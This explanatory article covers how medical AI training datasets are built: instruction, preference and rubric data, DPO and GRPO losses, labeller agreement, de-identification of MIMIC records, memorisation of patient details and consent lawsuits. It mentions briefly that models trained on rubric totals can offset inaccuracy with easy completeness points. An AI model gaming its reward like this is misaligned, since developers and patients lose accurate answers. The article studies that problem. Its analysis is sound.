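# How clinical instruction and preference datasets for AI are built, and what limits their quality

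## What the datasets contain and how a model learns from them

Clinical instruction and preference datasets are collections of medical examples that developers use to adapt a general language model to health care. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from the probabilities it has computed for every possible next one. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, uses enormous amounts of general text. The model gains plenty of medical knowledge from this stage but does not learn to answer questions consistently. Given a patient's question, a freshly pretrained model may continue the text as a web page would instead of answering.

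An instruction dataset pairs requests with the answers the model should learn to give. A preference dataset holds requests with two or more answers each, and a judgement of which is preferred. Developers have since added two other forms. A rubric lists checkable criteria, often weighted, for scoring answers to one request. The other form is a question with a single answer that a program can check. Physicians write some of this material, some comes from patient records and online consultations, and other language models generate a large share. Whatever the source, training pushes the model toward the recorded answer or judgement without checking whether it is medically correct.

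### One question in four forms

In an invented example, a 64-year-old patient takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. A routine blood test shows a potassium level of 5.8 mmol/L, above the laboratory's upper limit of normal, 5.0. The patient asks whether this is dangerous and what to do. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and a high enough level can disturb heart rhythm.

In an instruction dataset, the question comes with one answer to imitate:

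> Today, call the practice that prescribes your lisinopril. The drug can raise potassium, and 5.8 is high enough that they should repeat the test soon and check your kidneys. Don't stop the tablets or change the dose until you've spoken to them. If your heart flutters, you feel faint or your muscles become weak, go to an emergency department now.

A preference dataset might hold the same answer, marked as preferred, next to a rejected one:

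> Lisinopril often raises potassium a little, so this is nothing to worry about. Eat fewer bananas, drink plenty of water and mention the result at your next check-up.

The rejected answer is fluent, friendly and right about the drug. A hurried labeller could easily pick it.

A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. The patient and the points below are invented, but the format follows HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each rubric item as having a criterion, a positive or negative point value and a note of whether a given answer met the criterion.

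| Criterion | Points | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the patient to contact the prescriber the same day | +8 | met | not met |
| Names symptoms that call for emergency care | +7 | met | not met |
| Explains that lisinopril can raise potassium | +5 | met | met |
| Asks about potassium supplements and salt substitutes | +4 | not met | not met |
| Suggests that the result can wait for a routine visit | −8 | not met | met |

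The last form has one checkable answer. For example, if the patient takes lisinopril, amlodipine, hydrochlorothiazide and atorvastatin, the question could be which of the four most likely raised the potassium. The reference label, the answer the dataset records as correct, is lisinopril, and a few lines of code can compare a model's choice with it. But this version leaves out much of the original problem. It covers pharmacology but not urgency, which the patient needed to hear about.

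### Learning from answers

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model to reproduce the answers in an instruction dataset. For one example, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

```
L_SFT = − Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here x is the request, y_t is the token at position t of the recorded answer, and y_<t is the tokens before it. π_θ is the probability the model gives to that token, θ is all the adjustable numbers in the model, and Σ_t adds up the terms for the whole answer. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference here is that developers mask the request, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers and not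 patients' questions.

This loss gives every token equal weight, so "today", perhaps the most important word in the model answer above, counts as much as "the". The example also contains no bad answer for the model to learn to avoid, so if the dataset's answer is bad, the model is trained to reproduce it. Nazar, Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians, describe a similar case in which a patient who feels fine asks about stopping a blood pressure drug and the recorded answer is yes. They recommend keeping such items out of the data. If the item were left in, the loss would fall each time the model moved closer to "yes".

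Terms vary between the two fields. Nazar and colleagues describe each item as a triple of instruction, input and output, and use "supervised fine-tuning" to mean continued pretraining on medical text. Lambert, like most machine learning authors, uses the term for the step described here.

### Learning from comparisons

A verdict gives the model nothing to imitate, so preference data needs another route. The older one goes through a reward model, a model trained on preference data to score answers. It is usually a language model that developers have refitted to put out a single number for a request and an answer. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons:

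```
P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b),    where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the reward model scores the "call today" answer at 2.0 and the "bananas" answer at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a labeller prefers the first. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded verdict: 0.20 if the labeller did choose the first answer, 1.70 if the labeller chose the second. Either way, training moves the scores toward the label. Only differences matter, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and a pair of two dangerous answers still produces a winner.

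In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training also penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting version, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with this loss for each pair:

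```
L_DPO = − log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) )
                     − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )
```

x is again the request, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is now the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The positive number β sets how tightly training ties the model to that copy. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms of ratios are zero, and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the copy.

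Rafailov and colleagues also showed that DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model currently ranks it the wrong way round, and they found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But the weighting can amplify labelling errors. If a labeller clicks on the bananas answer by mistake and the model already ranks the safer answer higher, the mistaken pair gets a large weight. In the researchers' tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older method on sentiment, summaries and general dialogue, but they tested no medical tasks.

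### Learning from scores

A dataset of rubrics or checkable questions holds requests and a means of scoring answers, but it need not contain any answer to imitate. The model writes the answers during training. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each request, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty again discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

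Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 for four answers to the potassium question would become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four rewards were the same, the request would contribute nothing beyond the drift penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies results in groups where nearly all answers score alike, as Lambert discusses. If only one answer in sixteen matches the reference label, its reward becomes +3.9. This is useful if the question is hard, but harmful if the label is wrong and the matching answer is a mistake that the model seldom makes.

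For a checkable question the reward is 1 or 0. For a rubric, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute

```
r = Σ_j w_j · c_j / Σ_j w_j
```

where w_j is the weight of criterion j and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A second language model acts as judge and decides each c_j. A checkable question is then a rubric with one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so the reward stays between 0 and 1. HealthBench keeps negative points, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out the sum: points earned, minus any penalties, over the total of the positive points. By that rule the preferred potassium answer scores 20/24, or 0.83, and the rejected one −3/24, or −0.13. With the last criterion turned round they score 0.88 and 0.16. GRPO gives the same result with either convention,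 since the two scores differ only by a shift and a scale, and its normalisation cancels both.

A single total can hide a missed criterion, though. An answer that never mentions a same-day call but meets the other three positive criteria still earns 16 of 24 points. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* that models can make up for inaccuracy with easy points for completeness. They trained models on one group of criteria at a time instead, and HealthBench scores rose modestly, from 0.750 to 0.761 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

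An experiment by Gunjal and colleagues shows how much the form of the data matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HealthBench prompts in several ways. On 1,000 held-out prompts, the model scored 20.4% after supervised fine-tuning on expert answers and 34.8% after GRPO with the human-written rubrics. The comparison favours rubric training because the test also used rubrics, but a gap of 14 points is hard to explain by that alone.

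### Agreement and error

All four forms depend on somebody's judgement, and the usual check is to have two people judge the same items. Raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is far more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

p_o is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two physicians each sort 100 answers into safe and unsafe. Both say safe for 85 and unsafe for 5, and they split on 10, with each of them calling 5 of those safe. They agree on 90%. But each says "safe" 90% of the time, so chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Had they agreed on 45 safe and 45 unsafe answers, the same 90% would have given a kappa of 0.80.

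That is Cohen's version, which estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists others, including one that treats chance as a fair coin toss, and by that definition the first pair of physicians would also reach 0.80. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without its definition and the mix of verdicts behind it.

Kappa measures agreement between labellers, not correctness, so two physicians who share an outdated potassium threshold can have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, treat every reference label as an estimate of the answer that a conscientious physician would give. Label noise is the difference between the label and that answer. Random errors, such as misreading a laboratory value or clicking the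 wrong button, partly cancel over many examples. Systematic errors don't, because they all point the same way. The labels that Ye and colleagues examined came partly from scripts that calculate medical scores, and a wrong formula in such a script corrupts every label that depends on it. Similarly, if all labellers like a soothing tone, collecting more comparisons will only reinforce that preference.

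Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from AI models have little noise but more bias. Price is a reason to use AI labels, which Lambert estimates cost less than a cent each, compared with a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, for a human preference label. The rule probably understates the bias of human labels in medicine, where labellers may have had the same training and follow the same national guidelines.

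### Pretraining text and test sets

Unlike instruction and preference data, pretraining text has no marked request and no judgment of quality. The model learns to predict every token, whether the text comes from a cardiology textbook or a forum post recommending potassium tablets for cramp.

Test sets are harder to tell apart from training data because both contain questions, reference labels and rubrics; they differ in how researchers use them. A test measures how a model handles new questions only if the model has not trained on them, and researchers now often turn parts of tests into training rewards. OpenAI built HealthBench for evaluation, but Lan and colleagues trained on 4,000 of its 5,000 examples and tested on the remaining 1,000, and Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 for training in the experiment above. Researchers have done something similar with MedCalc-Bench, the set of score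 calculations that Ye and colleagues audited, which has its own training portion. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports that the best published result on it, 74%, came from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Krohn-Grimberghe got 81–85% without any training by giving the model the calculator's specification along with the question.

Holding out 1,000 HealthBench rubrics for testing prevents the model from memorising the test examples. It protects less against systematic errors, because those rubrics come from the same project as the 4,000 used for training. If both sets contained the same error, the model would learn it in training and then gain points for it in the test.

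### Scale, and what laboratories disclose

The first open medical datasets appeared in 2023 and were cheap to make. ChatDoctor drew on online consultations, and AlpaCare's developers had GPT-4 expand 167 expert-written examples into about 52,000. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues released a medical dataset of 20,000 prompts with rubrics written by GPT-4o. For comparison, Lambert estimates that about a million prompts are enough for the instruction-tuning stage of a strong general model.

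Commercial efforts have involved far more physicians. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced a new model on 8 April, Meta wrote that it had "collaborated with over 1,000 physicians to curate training data" for more factual and comprehensive health answers. "Curate" could mean writing answers, comparing them, drafting rubrics or deleting bad examples. The announcement gives no further details about the data, such as the number of examples, the physicians' specialties and countries, or any measure of how far they agreed. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reported a score of 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, ahead of all rivals in Meta's comparison and slightly above GPT-5.4. Kahn also noted that Meta had boosted benchmark results for its previous model, Llama 4, with specialised versions that it never released. Outsiders cannot tell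 how much the physicians' work contributed to Muse Spark's score, or how closely that work resembled the test.

Other companies do the same as Meta. Lambert describes industry practice as opaque and says companies see human data as a major technical advantage, which gives them little reason to publish it. Most of the detailed evidence on clinical training data therefore comes from open datasets and experiments on models much smaller than the ones patients use.

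## Making examples from patient records and online consultations

Hospitals hold more clinical text than any group of physicians could write for a dataset, but privacy law prevents developers from accessing most of it. The main exception is MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital records, many from intensive care. PhysioNet, an online repository of medical research data, distributes it to approved researchers. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) reports that most existing instruction data made from patient records comes from MIMIC.

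An invented hospital note can show how a record becomes a training example:

> Alan Reyes, 64, admitted 14 March 2025 to Lakeside General. K 6.3. Lisinopril held. K 4.6 on day 2. Home on amlodipine. Repeat bloods in 1 week with own doctor.

K is potassium, and "held" means that the doctors paused the drug.

### Permission and access

US hospitals can share de-identified records for research without asking each patient, because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not restrict records once a hospital has properly removed the identifying details. Researchers who want to use MIMIC must still take a course in human subjects research, obtain credentials from PhysioNet and sign a data use agreement for each dataset, according to its access page. Students must also name their supervisor as a reference. Approval may take several business days.

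Version 1.5.0 of the PhysioNet agreement has ten terms. Users promise not to try to identify any person or institution, not to share access with anyone else, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research, which on a plain reading rules out training a commercial product. Anyone who openly publishes results must also release the code behind them. Users must promptly report any details they find that might identify someone, so PhysioNet evidently doesn't assume that its de-identification is perfect.

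### Removing the identifying details

HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify patient records. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifier, including names, record numbers and all parts of a date except the year. Under expert determination, a qualified person certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Removing the listed items may not be enough. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives the example of a child with cancer who could be identified from the combination of a specialist hospital's name, a rare diagnosis and a date of service. Hospital names aren't a listed category, but the paper argues that Safe Harbor's catch-all for other unique characteristics covers them.

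Nobody can remove identifying details from millions of notes by hand, so hospitals use software, and its accuracy varies with the notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found only 39% of the names in a set of PhysioNet nursing notes after training on notes from elsewhere. Older tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%. Newer language models can do better. The paper on institution-specific prompting cites a test on 250 clinical letters in which models running on local computers removed about 99.2% of identifying details. Even at that rate, about 8,000 identifiers would remain in 100,000 notes that had ten each.

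Developers usually prefer to remove too much, because missing a name breaches privacy, while deleting a clinical term only loses information. That loss still matters in training data, since a filter that removes "Parkinson" as a surname deletes a diagnosis. MIMIC-IV, the current version, replaces each removed detail with three underscores, so the invented note would begin "___, 64, admitted ___". If the underscores get into the recorded answers, a model will learn to write them.

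### Writing and checking the question

The next step is to choose notes. Discharge summaries are popular because they condense a hospital stay into a page or two. MIMIC-Instr, an instruction dataset that Cui and colleagues analysed, draws on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. It covers one stay at a time, averaging 7.2 days, and 84.5% of its patients have only one visit.

Then a clinician or a teacher model (a model that generates or grades the data another model learns from) writes the question and answer. For the invented note, a natural question is why the doctors paused lisinopril, and the answer might be that the drug can raise potassium, which was 6.3. This is almost certainly right, but the reason isn't in the note. It comes from general knowledge, and a reviewer has to decide whether that is acceptable in a dataset meant to teach a model to answer only from the record. Asking for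 the potassium level on day 2 avoids the problem, but it only tests whether a model can find a number.

*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou et al., 2025) describes four question sets built on MIMIC, three of which differ in how much of the work clinicians did. Physicians wrote RadQA's 3,074 questions about radiology reports. For EHRNoteQA, GPT-4 wrote 962 questions and three clinicians refined them. Two language models wrote EHR-DS-QA, and a physician reviewed 506 of its question-answer pairs and marked 478 as correct, so about one in eighteen failed. Developers who skip this review leave such pairs in their data.

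### Choosing a teacher model and releasing the data

The strongest language models run on their providers' servers, so using one as a teacher means sending the notes to its provider. The agreement forbids sharing access to the data but does not mention language models. In *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services*, guidance issued on 24 September 2025, PhysioNet interprets the agreement as prohibiting users from sending data to third parties through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send text to another. Outside services must not retain any MIMIC data, and PhysioNet strongly recommends models that researchers run on their own machines.

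The guidance then sets conditions for using cloud services anyway. Users must verify that the service does not keep the text, train on it or let employees read it. PhysioNet warns that a service promising "zero data retention" may still leave copies in logs or caches, and tells users to avoid any service they can't fully check. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the prohibition. A cautious team will use a local model as the teacher, even though it is weaker.

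Not every project faces this choice. EHRNoteQA used GPT-4 on MIMIC notes in 2024, before the guidance. Cui and colleagues used Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro on records from an academic medical centre's own repository, which PhysioNet's agreement does not cover.

The restrictions also limit comparisons between models. In *Me-LLaMA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their medical models on 12 datasets but compared them with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on only eight, because privacy concerns kept them from sending clinical text to those two models.

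PhysioNet's guidance also covers data derived from MIMIC, so a question-and-answer pair built from a MIMIC note is subject to the same agreement as the note. Xie and colleagues therefore released their MIMIC-based examples only to people with PhysioNet credentials, and they also require an agreement for access to the trained models. Most of their other examples are openly available. Outsiders need credentials to check the examples made from real patients' records.

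### Instructions that depend on the order of events

A model can learn little about chronic illness from a single hospital stay. For *MedAlign*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) had clinicians write instructions for real, long records. The dataset has 303 instructions with answers, and the records cover 10.7 years on average. Cui and colleagues found that 55.3% of the instructions concerned the last quarter of the patient's record and 29.5% the last twentieth, about six months of an average record. They also found that 71.3% required only retrieving a fact, not combining several. Doctors care most about recent events, but the clinicians writing the instructions may also have avoided the hard work of reading ten years of notes.

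Cui and colleagues had Gemini do the reading for TIMER. They converted each patient's visits into one dated text, cut it into pieces short enough for the model they were training, and asked for questions, answers and the dates of the supporting evidence. They then computed where each piece of evidence fell:

```
P = (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)
```

T is the date of the evidence, and T_min and T_max are the dates of the first and last visits in the piece. In one of the researchers' examples, a patient with lung cancer has a record that runs from January 2020 to December 2022. The tumour became resistant to a targeted drug in September 2021, which gives a P of 0.57, and the doctors later went back to the original chemotherapy. A model that reads only the beginning and end of the record finds chemotherapy both times but misses why the doctors returned to it. Similarly, when Gemini wrote questions,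 it tended to use early and late events more than those in the middle.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 of these pairs. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and its grades correlated closely with clinicians' (0.94 for correctness). The table gives the percentage of answers graded correct. TIMER-Bench is a second test, which a language model wrote from other patients' records.

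| Model | MedAlign | TIMER-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after 5,000 TIMER pairs | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after short medical questions and answers | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after TIMER training | 60.4 | 69.2 |

The third row shows the result of training on AlpaCare's dataset, which is about ten times as large as TIMER's but made almost no difference. A few thousand examples built from records therefore seem to teach a model to read records better than tens of thousands built without them. But the untrained Qwen model beat the trained Llama model on both tests, so the choice of starting model mattered more than the data. Each figure also has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so Qwen's gains of about two points are only weak evidence that the training helped.

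TIMER's more specific idea, that the spread of questions over time matters, has less support. TIMER compares three training sets of equal size built from the same patients, with questions concentrated on recent events, concentrated on both ends of the record, or spread evenly. On MedAlign the recent set did best, with 55.5% correct against 53.5% for the ends and 50.8% for the even spread. On a version of TIMER-Bench with evenly spread questions, the even set came first, but only by 64.5% to 63.7% over the recent set. These rankings are plausible, though the differences are mostly smaller than the margins of error. Llama's headline scores are identical to those of the set weighted toward both ends, and Gemini produces that weighting by default. Most of TIMER's benefit therefore came from training on long records, not from correcting Gemini's neglect of the middle of the record.

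Three clinicians reviewed 100 pairs from TIMER-Bench and scored them 98 out of 100 for accuracy and 80 for the complexity of the reasoning over time. Cui and colleagues report no such review of the 5,000 training pairs.

### Mixing notes with literature and guidelines

Few developers rely on notes alone. Xie and colleagues combined notes with many other sources to make 214,595 examples for Me-LLaMA, a family of models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The counts they list for each source, grouped below, add up to 219,484, slightly more than the stated total.

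| Source | Examples | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpaCare's model-written instructions | 52,000 | 24% |
| Research articles and abstracts | 42,450 | 19% |
| Medical flash cards | 34,000 | 15% |
| MIMIC records | 30,000 | 14% |
| Online consultations | 20,000 | 9% |
| General conversation | 20,000 | 9% |
| A database of relations between medical terms | 10,000 | 5% |
| Consumer health questions and a medical wiki | 9,034 | 4% |
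| Clinical guidelines | 2,000 | 1% |

Convenience seems to have shaped these proportions. Guidelines, the closest thing in the list to agreed medical advice, make up 1%. Research articles supply 40,000 examples. Their tasks are to summarise an article, predict its keywords or write its next sentence, so the answers already exist in the text. Tasks for the MIMIC records include answering questions, summarising, and predicting whether the patient will die.

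Instruction tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of exam questions, from 0 to 42.7%. A score of zero on multiple-choice questions means that the model was not giving usable answers, so much of the gain must come from learning the format. For summaries of radiology reports, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary rose from 0.172 to 0.400. For research articles, the same measure fell from 0.168 to 0.116, even though the mixture contained 10,000 article summaries. Xie and colleagues did not train a version without the notes, so it is unknown how much the 30,000 MIMIC examples contributed. The models could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, too few for the long histories that TIMER uses.

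### Online consultations

On some websites, patients describe a problem in writing and a doctor replies. These exchanges already resemble instruction data and, unlike hospital notes, contain the patient's own words. For *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) collected about 100,000 of them from one such site, HealthCareMagic. They considered having a language model write the dialogues instead, but expected the results to be too specific and too uniform.

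Li and colleagues cleaned the conversations in four steps. Software removed very short conversations, most of which contained nothing useful. People removed replies with errors, though the researchers do not report how many or who judged them. The researchers then deleted details identifying patients and doctors, and corrected the grammar with the program LanguageTool. They trained LLaMA-7B first on 52,000 general instructions, then on the consultations. The second stage took three hours on six graphics processors.

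Li and colleagues tested ChatDoctor on about 10,000 exchanges from another site, iCliniq, measuring how closely its answers resembled the doctors' replies in meaning. ChatDoctor scored 0.8446 and ChatGPT 0.8406. With so many questions, even a difference of 0.004 is statistically clear, but it is too small to matter to a patient. The score also measures resemblance, not correctness. In one exchange, a patient with a headache on one side worried about a brain tumour. The iCliniq doctor and ChatDoctor both suggested sinusitis, and Li and colleagues counted this in ChatDoctor's favour over ChatGPT. Neither the doctor nor the model had examined the patient, and the exchange doesn't record what the headache turned out to be.

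Short replies can also depend on information missing from the dataset. Suppose a patient attaches a blood test and asks whether to worry, and the doctor answers, "The report is fine, continue the same tablets." This may be good advice in the consultation, but a text dataset omits the attachment, so the example trains a model to approve a report that isn't in its input. The doctor might also have asked two questions before answering, or known that the patient would be back the next day. Filtering out the shortest conversations removes some of these examples, but a long reply can depend just as much on a missing photograph.

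ChatDoctor's model is obsolete, but its data is still used. Li and colleagues published both collections openly, and all the online consultations in Me-LLaMA's mixture come from them. Xie and colleagues list the collections' copyright as reserved by HealthCareMagic and iCliniq.

### What records leave out or distort

Clinicians write notes for colleagues, insurers and lawyers, not to train AI. The notes often record a decision without the reasoning, as the invented note does. A colleague can work out why the doctors paused lisinopril, but the reasoning behind rarer decisions, such as not ordering a scan, is harder to reconstruct. A teacher model asked to explain one of these will produce a plausible reason that may not be the real one.

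Copied text causes a different kind of error. Clinicians often start today's note from yesterday's, so "K 6.3" may still appear on day 3, a day after the potassium returned to normal. A question about the current potassium level then gets a wrong reference label, even though the note was transcribed correctly. Copying also repeats some passages many times in the training data, and *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) notes that models are more likely to reproduce repeated text.

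Payment also affects what clinicians write. In the US, the diagnoses and procedures in a record help determine what a hospital can charge, so clinicians have a reason to list every billable condition, including some unrelated to the visit. A model trained to summarise such notes may learn to give minor diagnoses as much prominence as the one that brought the patient in. Notes can also contain stigmatising descriptions of patients, and hospital databases leave out people who rarely reach a hospital.

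Finally, the record usually stops when the patient leaves. The invented patient goes home on amlodipine, and the note doesn't show whether the repeat blood test happened or whether another doctor restarted lisinopril. The record does include deaths in hospital, which is one reason predicting them is a popular task. For most treatment decisions, the dataset can show what the doctors did but not whether it worked, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy what they did.

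### Models that reproduce their notes

Language models can memorise passages of their training text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters after fine-tuning on patient records. In 10,000 outputs, the researchers found 3,192 items of protected health information, HIPAA's term for health details tied to an identifiable person. They detected the items with software, then checked each by hand against the original notes. The researchers did not de-identify the records because they wanted to measure the danger directly, so the figure doesn't apply to a model trained on MIMIC. But the outputs also contained histories of alcohol and drug use, which de-identification leaves in place as clinical content.

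Removing names from the recorded answers prevents the most direct way a model learns to repeat them. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) did this with German discharge letters to study what a model learns about people when it isn't trained to repeat their details. The model had to write the section on further treatment, and the researchers masked every identifier they detected in that section before trying to extract personal details from the trained model.

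It is unclear how much patient information a real attacker could extract. According to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, most tests on clinical models give the attacker part of a patient's note and check whether the model continues it word for word or reveals that the note was in its training data. Few real attackers would already have that much of the note. AlMannaa and colleagues instead asked models questions about MIMIC patients without providing any notes, and concluded that smaller models memorised more. However, a model could also answer such questions correctly by guessing from typical cases.

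Even so, the possibility is a good reason to restrict access to models trained on patient notes, as Xie and colleagues did. Another option is to train on fully synthetic notes, which describe no real patient.

### Recorded consultations and consent

Recordings of consultations could fill some of the gaps in written notes, because doctors often explain their reasoning aloud. Many US clinics now record consultations with "ambient" AI tools, which transcribe the conversation and draft the note. "Health Systems Are Facing Legal Challenges In Training AI Models" (Ben Walker, *MedCity News*, November 2026) describes multiple lawsuits over patient consent and the sharing of recordings with outside companies. Several such suits concern Abridge, which makes one of these tools.

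The case most directly about training is a lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, which Van Alstin reported on 29 November 2026 in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The plaintiffs allege that recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products. They also allege that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent and in some cases left out the details about training. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

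Training is a smaller part of the California cases. The law firm Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on 8 April against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, mainly alleges that they recorded patients without informed consent. It mentions "model improvement" once, in a list of purposes for which people or systems may have accessed the recordings, and makes that claim only "upon information and belief". It also alleges that the organisations wanted the tool partly to capture more billable services.

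An earlier suit, against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, also casts doubt on the written record. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports the complaint's allegation that Abridge's tool automatically added statements to patients' charts that they had consented to the recording. The plaintiff denies having consented. If so, a dataset built from those charts would contain false statements that no clinician wrote. The suit estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California's recording law allows $5,000 for each violation, so a hospital that lost such a case could owe hundreds of millions of dollars. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported another class action in November, under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

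De-identification would not settle these claims, because California's law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. HIPAA's two routes govern what a hospital may do with information it already holds. Patients may also struggle to find out what a recording contains. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* covers one of the first US rulings on the subject. A judge in Washington state held that audio from the exam room is administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes, and that patients have no right to it.

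## Generating examples with other models

Developers who can't get patient records, or can't publish what they make from them, can have a language model write the examples. No patient has to consent, and anyone can download the dataset. But the medical content then comes from that model, so the examples include its mistakes.

### Self-instruct

The standard method, self-instruct, starts from a small set of tasks written by people and has a model write thousands more like them. *AlpaCare* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version first released in 2023. Clinicians wrote 167 seed tasks, varying the topic, the kind of person asking, the type of task and the difficulty. One of the easiest, meant for a pharmacy student, is to sort penicillin, lamivudine and fluconazole into antibiotics, antivirals and antifungals.

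Software then repeatedly drew three seed tasks at random, and GPT-4 wrote 12 similar ones each time. After a filter removed near-duplicates, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), a weaker model than GPT-4, answered the remaining tasks, producing 52,000 task-and-answer pairs. A clinician checked 50 of the answers and marked 49 correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anything up to about 11%, so the dataset might contain anywhere from a few dozen wrong answers to more than 5,000.

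The filter used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and removed tasks that scored above 0.7 against another task. The score measures shared wording rather than shared content. "List the side effects of metoprolol" and "List the side effects of lisinopril" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the filter would remove one of them, although they concern different drugs. "What problems can metoprolol cause?" scores only 0.18 against the first, so the filter would keep it, although it is the same question.

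Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on the 52,000 pairs to make AlpaCare, and compared it with other medical models built on LLaMA. GPT-3.5-turbo acted as judge, comparing each model's answers with those of four commercial models. On 1,000 patient questions from the iCliniq website, AlpaCare won 53.6% of comparisons on average, and the next best model won 29.5%. But GPT-3.5-turbo had also written AlpaCare's training answers, so its scores may have favored its own style. When Claude-2, a model from a different company, was the judge, AlpaCare still came first, but its lead halved, with scores of 38.8% and 26.7%.

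Three medical students also compared a larger AlpaCare model with its strongest rival of the same size on 100 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred AlpaCare's answer for helpfulness on 69 prompts and for correctness on 54. On MedQA exam questions, AlpaCare scored 35.5%, and a model trained on 52,000 general examples scored 35.7%. The medical examples evidently taught the model how to respond to a request but added little medical knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues had expected.

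### Source texts, scores and filters

ChatGPT answered AlpaCare's tasks from what it had learned in training, so a reviewer has no document to check the answers against. Later developers usually give the teacher model a text to work from. *Towards Democratizing Multilingual Large Language Models for Medicine* (Zhou, Parmar and Bhatti, 2024) uses GPT-4o-mini to condense a medical text and then write one multiple-choice and one short-answer question about it. Two other models score each question-answer pair from 0 to 1 for consistency, factual accuracy and sound reasoning.

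Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FineMedLM-o1*, built a longer pipeline on the same idea:

1. Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote two instructions for each of 420,000 medical texts from the web.
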